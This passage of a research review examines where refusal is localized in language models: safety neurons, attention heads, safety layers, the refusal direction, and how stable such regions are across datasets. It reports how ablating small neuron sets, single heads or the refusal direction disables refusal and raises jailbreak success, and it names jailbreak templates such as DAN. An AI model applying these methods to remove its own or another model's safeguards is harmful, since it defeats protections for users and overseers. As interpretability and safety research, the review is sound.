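| Llama-2-7B-chat, mathematics | 24.8% | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attack success | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mathematics | 75.9% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, attack success | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 43.6% | 43.6% | 42.1% |

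The judge looked for keywords, so it could have counted gibberish as a success. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because a model that writes gibberish cannot work through a word problem, and accuracy on the mathematics test did not collapse. That accuracy also suggests that the selection, which used only harmful requests, did not simply pick neurons the model needs to read any request.

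The neurons differ by language, though. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the sets of neurons for any two languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. The 0.5% therefore looks more like what the model needs to refuse in English than what it needs to refuse in any language.

The two studies also disagree about location. In Llama-2-7B-chat, 77% of the neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found were in attention layers, and switching off those in the first ten of 32 blocks was enough to break refusal almost completely. Chen and colleagues looked only at MLP neurons and found the highest change scores in Llama 2 mostly in the deep layers. The studies agree more on how much of the network matters than on which part. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes the disagreement over location but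 concludes that such studies together establish that safety mechanisms are highly sparse.

*Perturbation Probing* (2026) tests a much smaller set of 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B. It measures the refusal gap, which is how strongly the model favours words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. Switching the neurons off cut the gap by 64%, while switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Copying the original 50 neurons' activations from harmful requests into harmless ones reproduced 89.5% of the gap and made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tried. Six prompts is very few, and the model may still favour refusal after the gap shrinks by 64%.

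A lower refusal rate also does not necessarily mean more harmful answers. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that switching off 0.1% of MLP activations in eight Llama and Qwen models reduced refusal rates on 100 harmful prompts by 32 to 85 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 86% to 18%. But StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of 6% in the Llama models, compared with 31% in the Qwen models. Many of the Llama answers were apparently no longer refusals but were still of little use to someone with harmful aims.

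Attack papers from 2025 and 2026 report that interfering with ever smaller sets of neurons can weaken refusal.

### Units that serve both safety and utility

A small set of neurons can affect a model's safety without being dedicated to it. Chen and colleagues also trained models to be more helpful and looked for the neurons that changed most. About 15,000 neurons were on both this list and the safety list, or three quarters of each if both lists had the usual 20,000. Copying these shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one made it more helpful and less safe, while copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. The two kinds of training seem to rely on different activations of the same neurons.

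The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, makes room for such sharing. It treats safety training as teaching a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, with a few stock refusals to fall back on. A small number of components might be enough for that. Its proponents sort a model's units into four groups:

| | Matters for utility | Matters little for utility |
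|---|---|---|
| Matters for safety | Complex unit | Exclusive safety unit |
| Matters little for safety | Exclusive utility unit | Redundant unit |

In these terms, the set difference method of Wei and colleagues removes something close to the exclusive safety units and spares the complex ones. Sorting units this way is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because any two scores with a cutoff on each will produce four groups, and changing a cutoff changes which units fall in each group. Stronger evidence has to come from interventions. The proponents report that freezing 7.5% of components during fine-tuning preserved the model's safety, which suggests that those components matter for safety but doesn't show that safety is their only function.

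### Attention heads and layers

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. Disabling the head with the largest effect raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna. They chose this head separately for each request, so these figures could in principle come from many different heads.

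Zhou and colleagues addressed this objection in a further experiment, where they chose one head for a whole dataset, using the change in the model's final activations across all its harmful requests. Disabling that one head in Llama-2-7B-chat raised the attack success rate by 0.63 on one dataset and 0.58 on another. Disabling three heads raised it by 0.72 and 0.68. When they disabled more than three, the rate began to fall because the model increasingly wrote nonsense, which their judge counted as a failed attack. When they disabled each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn, most had a negligible effect on refusal. Accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks changed little after they disabled the safety heads.

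However, the result depends heavily on how a head is disabled. An attention head normally gives some earlier tokens much more weight than others. Zhou and colleagues got their large effects by making the head weight all earlier tokens equally, so that it still produced an output but could no longer pick out the words that matter. Shrinking a head's output to almost nothing changed the attack success rate by at most 0.03 when the heads were chosen for the whole dataset. The ten highest-scoring heads were also almost entirely different between the two methods.

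A head that outputs an undiscriminating average may pass misleading information to later layers, whereas a silenced head adds nothing and later layers still receive the output of other heads. Zhou and colleagues give the related explanation that safety heads extract information about harm from the request and an averaging head fails to do so. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing the heads of a smaller model one at a time never removed refusal, which fits the weak effect of silencing. Zeroing the whole first attention layer eliminated refusal phrases, but the model then produced gibberish for both harmful and harmless prompts.

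*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of the network as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. In their review of the method, Li, Su and colleagues describe a two-stage search for these layers. The first stage compares the model's internal vectors for pairs of requests. In the early layers, a harmful and a harmless request look about as similar as two harmless ones do, but in certain middle layers the harmful one begins to diverge. The second stage scales the weights of candidate layers up or down and measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which helps locate where the run starts and ends.

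*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the similarity comparison and calls the divergence direct evidence of safety layers, which overstates the result. The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so the pairs also differed in source and probably in style. Even a divergence caused only by harmfulness would show only where information about harm becomes visible. As with the attention heads that Wei and colleagues probed, that is weak evidence of where refusal is produced.

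### The refusal direction

Some researchers have studied the vector that passes from block to block, rather than individual units. Every attention layer and MLP adds its output to this vector. A direction is a fixed pattern across the vector's numbers, and a vector can contain more or less of it.

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), found one by subtraction:

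r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Removing the direction from an activation h means subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 0), then r̂ · h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). Both numbers have changed, but h′ contains nothing along r̂.

The intact chat models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction at every layer and token made them refuse much less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues therefore call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

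The result also holds on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes similar checks on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a direction computed from refused and non-refused prompts. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that removing the direction from seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models gave an average attack success rate above 90% under two judges, while accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics fell by half a point or less. By these measures, removing a direction disables refusal with less loss of general ability than removing weights did in Wei and colleagues' work.

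Later studies dispute that only one direction controls refusal. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can control it. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with non-negative weights, so it contains infinitely many directions. On this view, taking the difference between average activations finds one of many directions that work.

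*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct, though those for safety and content policy were more similar to each other than to the rest. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing harmless requests. An analysis that breaks activations into smaller features suggests this is because all the refusals share a core of features, while other features specific to each category shape how the refusal sounds. Removal tests also found several components of refusal, which would not be expected if refusal were a single direction.

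The original subtraction is also ambiguous because a chat model usually refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harmfulness with refusal. According to *Minionese*, a different Zhao and colleagues separated the two in 2025 by extracting a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. They showed by intervention that the two directions work separately. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

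The models that Orgad and colleagues pruned got worse at both refusing and judging harm. Because the two abilities have separate activation directions, it is more likely that the pruned weights served both than that the abilities are inseparable.

### Why the small sets need not coincide

A change that is small when measured in weights, neurons or directions may not be small by the other two measures. Each MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B-chat has 12,288 weights, 4,096 in each of three matrices. Removing 20,000 neurons would therefore remove about 246 million weights, nearly 4% of the model, but leave most neurons intact. Removing one weight from every row of the matrices leading into the MLPs' hidden layers would remove only 0.02% of the weights in those matrices, but it would alter the input to every MLP neuron.

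A single direction is a small part of the 4,096-dimensional space of Llama-2-7B-chat's vectors, but any number of units can contribute to it. Suppose 10,000 neurons contributed equally to the refusal direction. Removing the direction would remove their whole contribution, while removing 50 of the neurons would reduce it by only 0.5%. If five neurons supplied nearly all of the contribution, removing those five would do almost as much as removing the direction. We cannot tell which case is true just from finding a single direction. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranks heads by how far their outputs point along the refusal direction. Disabling a few of the top heads was enough to bypass refusal, so in the models tested, some of the contribution to the direction seems to be concentrated in a few heads.

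The locations may also be different steps in one process. Early attention layers could detect signs that a request is harmful, middle layers could represent whether it is, and later MLP layers could produce the refusal. Breaking any step would then stop the refusal. This fits the early attention neurons found by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, the middle safety layers, and the mostly deep MLP neurons that Chen and colleagues found in Llama 2. It fits Gemma less well, because the neurons there were mainly in the first and last layers.

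### Why removal does not show where refusal is stored

Damaging a component can stop a model from refusing even if refusal isn't stored there, as Zhou and colleagues showed. They replaced all the attention weights in a safety-trained model with those of the base model, from before any safety training, and the hybrid remained almost as safe as the original. Yet disrupting a single attention head in the safety-trained model made it answer most harmful requests. The model needed that head to refuse them, but most of what safety training had added was evidently elsewhere, or at least did not depend on changes to the attention weights.

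This also helps explain why so many of the neurons that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B-chat were in attention layers. These neurons may help the model interpret the prompt, which refusal depends on, using abilities learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, which have the same base model but different later training, share many of their safety heads.

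Setting a unit's activation to zero can give misleading results, because the unit may almost never take that value in normal use and later layers may respond to it in odd ways. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a more careful test across ten models. It replaces each candidate neuron's activation with its average on safe requests, to simulate a request that looked harmless to that neuron. The resulting change in refusal must then stand out from the changes produced by 300 control neurons drawn from similar layers. The procedure then repeats the search to find backup neurons, which take over when others fail. Without that step, a neuron that normally contributes to refusal could look irrelevant because another compensates for it.

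Evidence of sufficiency has the same limitation. In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) held a small set of MLP neurons at the average values they take on harmful requests. The larger of the two sets they tried in Qwen2.5-7B contained 0.23% of the neurons. Across four models and four kinds of jailbreak, fixing the activations reduced the average attack success rate to at most 2%. They describe the fixed activations as a signal that the request is harmful, which triggers refusal behaviour the model has already learned. The neurons could be sufficient to trigger a refusal even if the components that produce it lie entirely outside the set.

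## The case against a stable, separate safety region

Most researchers who have looked for safety weights, neurons or layers used a single collection of harmful requests. A different collection might have led them to different weights. If so, their results depend partly on the prompts, and it is misleading to call what they found a region of the model. Li and colleagues tested this by rerunning four published search methods on several datasets each, and came to doubt that the methods find a stable region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the related assumption that alignment training moves a model's weights in directions related to safety and little else, and were also sceptical of it.

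### Searching with ten datasets

Li and colleagues hold that a safety region worth the name should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
- Locality: changing it leaves other abilities alone.
- Convergent identifiability: searches with different safety datasets find the same region, even when the datasets cover different kinds of harm.

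Earlier studies had mostly tested reliability and locality and skipped convergent identifiability.

Three of the four methods are the SNIP and Wanda scores of Wei and colleagues (counted as one), the neuron search of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, and the search for safety layers. The fourth, NLSR, repairs safety after fine-tuning and picks out weights in the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model. For every method except the safety-layers search, Li and colleagues used the original researchers' dataset plus nine new samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. They measured agreement as intersection over union (IoU), which extends the Jaccard index to any number of sets:

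IoU = (weights in all ten regions) / (weights in at least one region)

They then subtracted the weights that matter most for ordinary tasks from each region and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Zhao, Zhang and colleagues | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
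| NLSR on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA weight | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR on Mistral-7B | LoRA weight | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A perfectly stable region would score 1. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to each dataset rather than a universal safety mechanism. NLSR's near-zero score on Mistral is hard to interpret. NLSR trains new LoRA weights before it searches them, and two training runs can reach similar behaviour with quite different weights. That could explain a low score, but not why NLSR scored so much higher on the other two models.

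The last column is stronger evidence against a safety region than the one before it. Suppose two regions have 100 weights each and share 60, so that their IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If 40 of the shared weights also matter for ordinary tasks, and none of the others do, subtracting those 40 leaves an IoU of 20/100, or 0.20. A fall like this means that weights shared across datasets are more likely than the rest to be utility weights. The weights most plausibly specific to safety are therefore the ones that change most from dataset to dataset. This is a particular problem for the set difference method of Wei and colleagues, which prunes exactly those weights.

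Other measurements show heavy overlap between the parts of a model that matter for safety and those that matter for utility. *LED-Merging* (2025) compared the top 20% of weights for each in Llama-3-8B models and found substantial overlap in most layers, more in attention than in MLP layers. In *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), more than 90% of the neurons most involved in ordinary tasks were also among those most involved in responding to jailbreak prompts, in three models and seven languages.

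A region can look stable or unstable depending on the order in which datasets are added. Using the neuron method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues started with the original dataset and added the nine new samples one at a time. The overlap seemed to settle, and the ninth sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order and added the original dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. The nine samples came from one source and were almost identical in average meaning, so resampling from that source to check the result would have missed this drop.

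Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. The regions that SNIP and Wanda identified overlapped more when the datasets were closer in meaning, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For the neuron method, the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28. There were only ten pairs of datasets, and the SNIP correlations for Llama-2-7B-chat were not statistically significant.

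Some of this variation could reflect real differences between subjects and languages. *Perturbation Probing* switched off 50 neurons that support refusal in general, and 7 of 17 replies about suicide changed from hedging to refusal, so the model apparently uses partly different neurons for that subject. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* reports more overlap among safety neurons for widely used languages than for languages with little training data. A model could therefore have real safety mechanisms that differ by subject and language and still fail the test of convergent identifiability.

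### The safety layers that did not replicate

Li and colleagues could reproduce the first stage of the search for safety layers, in which the comparison of internal vectors showed the same pattern with all ten sets of harmful questions. They could not reproduce the second stage, in which they scaled layers and counted refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests to find where the safety layers end.

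The evidence for a block of safety layers with definite edges is weak. Researchers trying to replicate the search for these layers did not have the original code for counting refusals, so they wrote a keyword matcher and also used GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed closely with a human rater, but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. The researchers then repeated the search with two other sets of 731 similar requests. For Llama 2, the refusal count peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which does not fit one continuous block. For Llama 3, it peaked at layers 13, 16 and 28.

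The apparent location of safety-critical weights also depends on the method used to find them. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) scores weights by how strongly they affect the rating of an automatic safety judge. In ordinary models, the critical weights by this score are concentrated in the middle layers, in the attention matrices that determine what information each head passes on. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, they are in the late MLP layers. Earlier searches had pointed to early attention layers and to deep MLP layers of Llama 2.

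### Alignment directions and fine-tuning

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that alignment training moves a model's weights along directions specific to safety. If so, a developer could use those directions to filter later updates without losing anything useful. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

They started from the change that alignment had made:

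Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base

Singular value decomposition ranks the directions in this change from largest to smallest. Let P be the projection onto the largest k of them. The researchers fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They split each resulting update Δ into two parts:

Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

PΔ is the part of Δ that lies along the main alignment directions. Adding only PΔ to the aligned model shows how much of the training's effect lies along those directions. The control experiments repeated the procedure with random directions.

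The harmful update did not lie along the main directions more than the mathematics update did. If those directions were about safety, it should have. Each update had about the same share of its squared size in the main directions as in random ones, yet the main directions had more influence on behaviour. The table, calculated from the researchers' published scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept half of all directions.

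| Model | Mathematics, main directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, main directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 43% | 56% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 0% | 44% | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 21% |

In Llama 2 7B, for instance, the full harmful update raised the harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Half of the update produced 52% of that increase, raising the score to 2.61.

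In every model, the main directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that training has a large effect in these directions whatever it teaches. The gains are uneven, however. In Llama 2 7B, choosing the main directions over random ones adds 10 points for mathematics and 31 for harmfulness, and the two smaller Qwen models also show a larger gain for harmfulness. But the mathematics scores are given to only two decimal places, so a single rounding step changes the figures in this table by between 4 and 14 points.

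In a more practical experiment, they trained on a mixture of one part harmful answers to four parts mathematics and removed the portion of the update along the main directions. Mathematics accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the main directions lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it did not reduce harmfulness any faster. If the main directions are slightly more associated with harm, the difference was too small to be useful for filtering.

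The researchers also compared the dominant directions of the updates with one another. The directions of harmful fine-tuning resembled those of mathematics training more than those of alignment, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes alignment. The design probably explains some of this, because the harmful and mathematics updates start from the same model and use the same training settings, while the alignment update comes from the developer's own, much longer training. When the researchers used their own safety training instead, the mathematics and safety updates were the most alike. However, that training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas Meta's chat version scores 1.74, so the result is weak evidence about safety directions. A further check with direct preference optimization, on the smallest Llama model, gave the same overall pattern.

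The models' activations on two sets of harmful prompts were not reliably more alike than their activations on harmful and useful prompts. This comparison covers many directions at once, so the result does not contradict the evidence for a refusal direction. If two kinds of prompt share 99 of their 100 main directions, the overlap score is 0.99, even if the remaining direction separates them perfectly. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes safety alone.

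Other researchers have found a cleaner separation. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), safety training with LoRA changed the weights in directions nearly orthogonal to the model's existing main directions, with a similarity typically below 0.1, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. This suggests that entanglement depends partly on how a developer trains refusal. *AsFT* (2025) reports that harmful updates are mostly orthogonal to the weight change from alignment, and presents this as evidence that the change encodes safety.

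### Entanglement with reasoning

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, found that refusal also shares neurons with mathematical reasoning. They paraphrased harmful requests so that the model would refuse them more reliably, then selected the MLP neurons that were among those whose activation rose most from original to paraphrase in every pair. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.26%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19%. Zeroing the selected neurons also cut mathematics accuracy by 18.19%, compared with 7.32% for the random neurons.

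Those neurons pass the reliability test but fail the locality test. By contrast, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues lost at most 3.5 points on school mathematics with their own safety neurons. So how entangled safety is with mathematics seems to depend on how researchers choose the neurons, and perhaps on how hard the mathematics is. The newer experiment also didn't match its random neurons for how active they normally are, and removing very active neurons may harm any demanding task.

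Fine-tuning experiments provide separate evidence. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on mathematics questions with worked reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.27% on average. When they trained the models only to copy information from the same questions, the rate hardly changed (−0.05%). Something about learning to reason, beyond exposure to the text, was weakening refusal.

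To explain this, they devised a score that is high when a group of neurons becomes both less active on harmful requests and more active on mathematics. During training, the score for safety neurons had an average correlation of 0.65 with the rise in harmful answers across four models, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. This fits the idea that safety and reasoning compete for the same neurons. However, the correlation was 0.54 for the gain on mathematics alone and 0.08 for the loss on harmful requests alone, so most of the score's predictive power came from the gain on mathematics.

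### Overlap compared with chance

The word "low" needs a baseline. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's weights would have 0.01% of the weights in common and 1.99% in one or the other, so their expected overlap is

0.0001 / 0.0199 ≈ 0.005

Li and colleagues used SNIP to select the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat for each of ten datasets. The ten sets had an intersection over union of 0.29, meaning that 29% of the weights selected for at least one dataset were selected for all ten. For ten random sets of the same size, the figure would be about 10⁻¹⁹, so in a model of seven billion weights they would be expected to share none.

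Ten-way overlap is also a strict measure, because a weight counts only if it appears in all ten regions. If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.29, then two of them must share at least two thirds of their weights on average. The regions found by different searches therefore overlap much more than 0.29 suggests. After utility weights were subtracted, the IoU was 0.18, which still implies that an average pair shares more than half of its weights, provided the regions are of similar size.

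However, regions can easily overlap more than chance would predict, because some weights score high on almost any text. One of the two factors in a Wanda score, the weight's own size, is the same for every dataset, so Wanda would produce overlapping regions even from unrelated datasets. This may explain why Wanda's overlaps are the highest in the table and fall by about half when the utility weights are removed. A better baseline would be the overlap between regions found with unrelated harmless datasets. The overlap that remains without the utility weights is more persuasive, but it could also come from something other than safety, such as the stock wording that refusals share.

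Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, report much higher stability. For each of ten models, they trained linear classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones using the activations of MLP neurons, then selected the neurons with unusually large classifier weights. When they changed only the random seed for training, the selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 76.8%, ranging from 63.3% to 90.5% across models. When they changed the source of the harmful prompts, the average was 90.2% and the lowest was 83.9%. An overlap of 90.2% means that two sets of equal size share about 95% of their neurons.

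This shows that low stability is not inevitable, but the comparison with Li and colleagues is uneven. NeST's figure comes from two datasets instead of ten, and keeping the benign prompts fixed throughout should make the result more stable. The classifier is also meant to find neurons that detect harmful prompts, which are not necessarily the ones that cause refusal. Behrouzi and colleagues made models much safer by training only the selected neurons. Their ablations vary the selection cutoff and the grouping of neurons, but none trains an equal number of random neurons, so it is hard to tell how much the selection mattered.

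### Different sets with the same effect

Even low overlap would not prove that a model has no localized safety mechanism. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal. Because of small differences in score, a search on one dataset might select one neuron and a search on another dataset might select the other. The overlap would be zero even though both searches had found the same mechanism.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, document this problem for neurons that predict when a model will make things up. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection. Sets selected from resampled data had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.45 to 0.69, and sets from different datasets overlapped by 0.29 at most. The neurons were useful even though the selection wasn't unique.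 Classifiers trained on one dataset did better than chance on the others, and suppressing the neurons changed the model's accuracy in both tests.

Experiments that test every combination of neurons also suggest that a behaviour need not depend on one unique set of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small models questions that need two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz then set a group of 12 neurons to the activations they have when the model is asked only for the country, which often made the model favour "France" over "Paris". Yavuz also tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) similarly found that several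 different circuits could each reproduce a small network's behaviour perfectly.

Li and colleagues allow for several explanations of their result. Safety could be spread out and depend on the input, a safety region could exist without a sharp boundary, or other neurons could take over when some are disabled. They present their findings as a diagnosis of the search methods and do not deny that those methods have worked in particular settings.

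The results of Ponkshe and colleagues also provide little evidence about sparse sets of weights. They studied linear subspaces, and changing one weight in each row of a matrix can alter its output in every direction. A model could therefore have a sparse set of safety weights and no safety subspace. Their work is more relevant to the low-rank part of Wei and colleagues' claim, but the two groups studied different directions. Wei and colleagues took theirs from the outputs a model produces while refusing, rather than from the changes that training made to its weights, as Ponkshe and colleagues did.

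### Testing regions across datasets

Overlap measures how many of the same weights two searches selected, but it matters more whether a region found with one dataset controls refusal on another. Researchers could test this by finding a region with each of ten datasets, removing each region from a fresh copy of the model, and testing every pruned copy on requests from all ten. If removing a region reduces refusal about as much on the other nine datasets as on its own, the searches have found a common mechanism, even if the regions share few weights. If it reduces refusal only on its own dataset, the sceptics are right about that method. Removing only the weights that all ten regions share, and separately only the rest of the weights in those regions, would show which of them matter.

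The test would need careful controls, because even random removal can have large effects. Targeted removal usually does more. In all six models covered by *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), it sharply reduced refusals relative to random removal. In *SafeEvo* (2026), removing a safety circuit from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered refusals from 61% to under 1%, but removing the same number of random components from every matrix also lowered them, to 23%. In Mistral, random removal slightly increased refusals, from 36% to 42%. Each of these random-removal figures comes from a single draw, and a fair test would use many.

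A random control should also match more than the number of components removed. In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal weakened a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while removing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This difference didn't show that the neurons held facts about capitals. Giving them the values they take on other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. In refusal experiments, the random weights should therefore match the chosen ones in size and in importance for ordinary tasks, and researchers should measure accuracy alongside refusal.

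Orgad and colleagues filled in a small part of such a table by testing their pruned models on HEx-PHI, which they had not used to choose the weights. Li and colleagues already have regions from ten datasets, but they compared only which weights the regions contain and left the connection between overlap and safe behaviour to future work.

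## The case that moderate pruning makes models harder to jailbreak

In work presented at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2024, Hasan and colleagues pruned three chat models to make them smaller, as an engineer would. Llama-2-7B-chat then refused more jailbreak prompts than it had before. Most researchers who prune a model to study refusal are instead trying to make refusal fail.

This is compatible with what Wei and colleagues found. They removed weights that score high for refusal, whereas ordinary Wanda pruning removes the weights with the lowest scores. A model could depend on a few crucial weights for its refusals and still refuse more reliably without some of the others.

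### 225 tasks in ten templates

Hasan and colleagues wrote 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories: misinformation, cybercrime, hate speech, substance abuse and other unlawful behaviour. They inserted each task into ten jailbreak templates, for a total of 2,250 prompts. Four templates assign the model a role, three disguise the task as part of another activity, and three use claims of special privileges.

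The experiments used Wanda to prune the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2 to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity, with no retraining. Attention matrices hold about a third of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights, so pruning them to 20% sparsity removes only around 6% of the model.

At 20% sparsity, Llama-2-7B-chat's refusal rate was on average 8.5 percentage points higher than before pruning. At 30%, it fell below the unpruned model's. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which refused least before pruning, hardly changed. Hasan and colleagues infer that pruning helps more when a model has had more safety training. The results fit that explanation, but the three models also differ in their base model and in almost everything else about their training.

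The average also hides large differences between templates. The table gives Llama-2-7B-chat's refusal rates for six of the ten, averaged over the five categories.

| Template | Unpruned | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 30% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIM | 87% | 92% | 98% | 86% |
| PERSONGPT | 72% | 72% | 84% | 86% |
| DAN | 42% | 52% | 52% | 54% |
| KEVIN | 70% | 70% | 73% | 70% |
| TOMNJERRY | 48% | 46% | 49% | 17% |
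| GAME | 31% | 33% | 27% | 10% |

The model's average refusal rate fell at 30% sparsity, but with the PERSONGPT and DAN templates it refused most often at that level. Two other templates, GAME and TOMNJERRY, account for much of the reversal in the average.

Hasan and colleagues checked whether pruning had damaged the model in other ways.

| Test of Llama-2-7B-chat | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
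| Science questions (ARC) | 52.90 | 52.90 | 53.41 | 53.41 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 78.55 | 78.18 | 77.91 | 76.87 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 48.32 | 48.10 | 47.49 | 47.04 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 45.57 | 45.40 | 45.84 | 45.02 |
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 71.74 | 71.43 | 70.72 | 71.03 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.71 | 17.82 | 18.20 | 15.47 |
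| Finding numbers in long documents (AltQA) | 52.19 | 52.63 | 51.97 | 48.68 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

They conclude that pruning caused no significant loss. This is fair at 20% sparsity, where the model solved 240 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, compared with 260 before pruning, a gap that could easily be chance. At 30% it solved 204, a drop of about a fifth that is harder to attribute to chance.

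Vicuna's score on the same test rose from 5.69 to 13.12 after 10% pruning. Deleting weights is unlikely to have improved Vicuna's arithmetic, so perhaps it began formatting its answers in a way the scoring program could read.

### Pruning as regularization

Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning with Wanda acts as regularization, which is anything that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely, so that it handles unfamiliar inputs better. Jailbreak templates are unusual texts, and a model that generalizes better might refuse a harmful request even when it appears inside one.

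Part of their evidence concerns attention. At each position, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens up to that point, and the entropy of the division measures how evenly it does so:

H = −Σ α_j log α_j

where α_j is the share that token j receives. Equal shares for four tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. Pruning lowered the average entropy on the jailbreak prompts, so attention became sharper. Hasan and colleagues then measured where it went:

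IgnoreJailbreak = (attention from task tokens to task tokens) / (all attention from task tokens)

A value of 1 would mean that the harmful task's tokens receive information only from one another, not from the template. The measure rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, as did the refusal rate.

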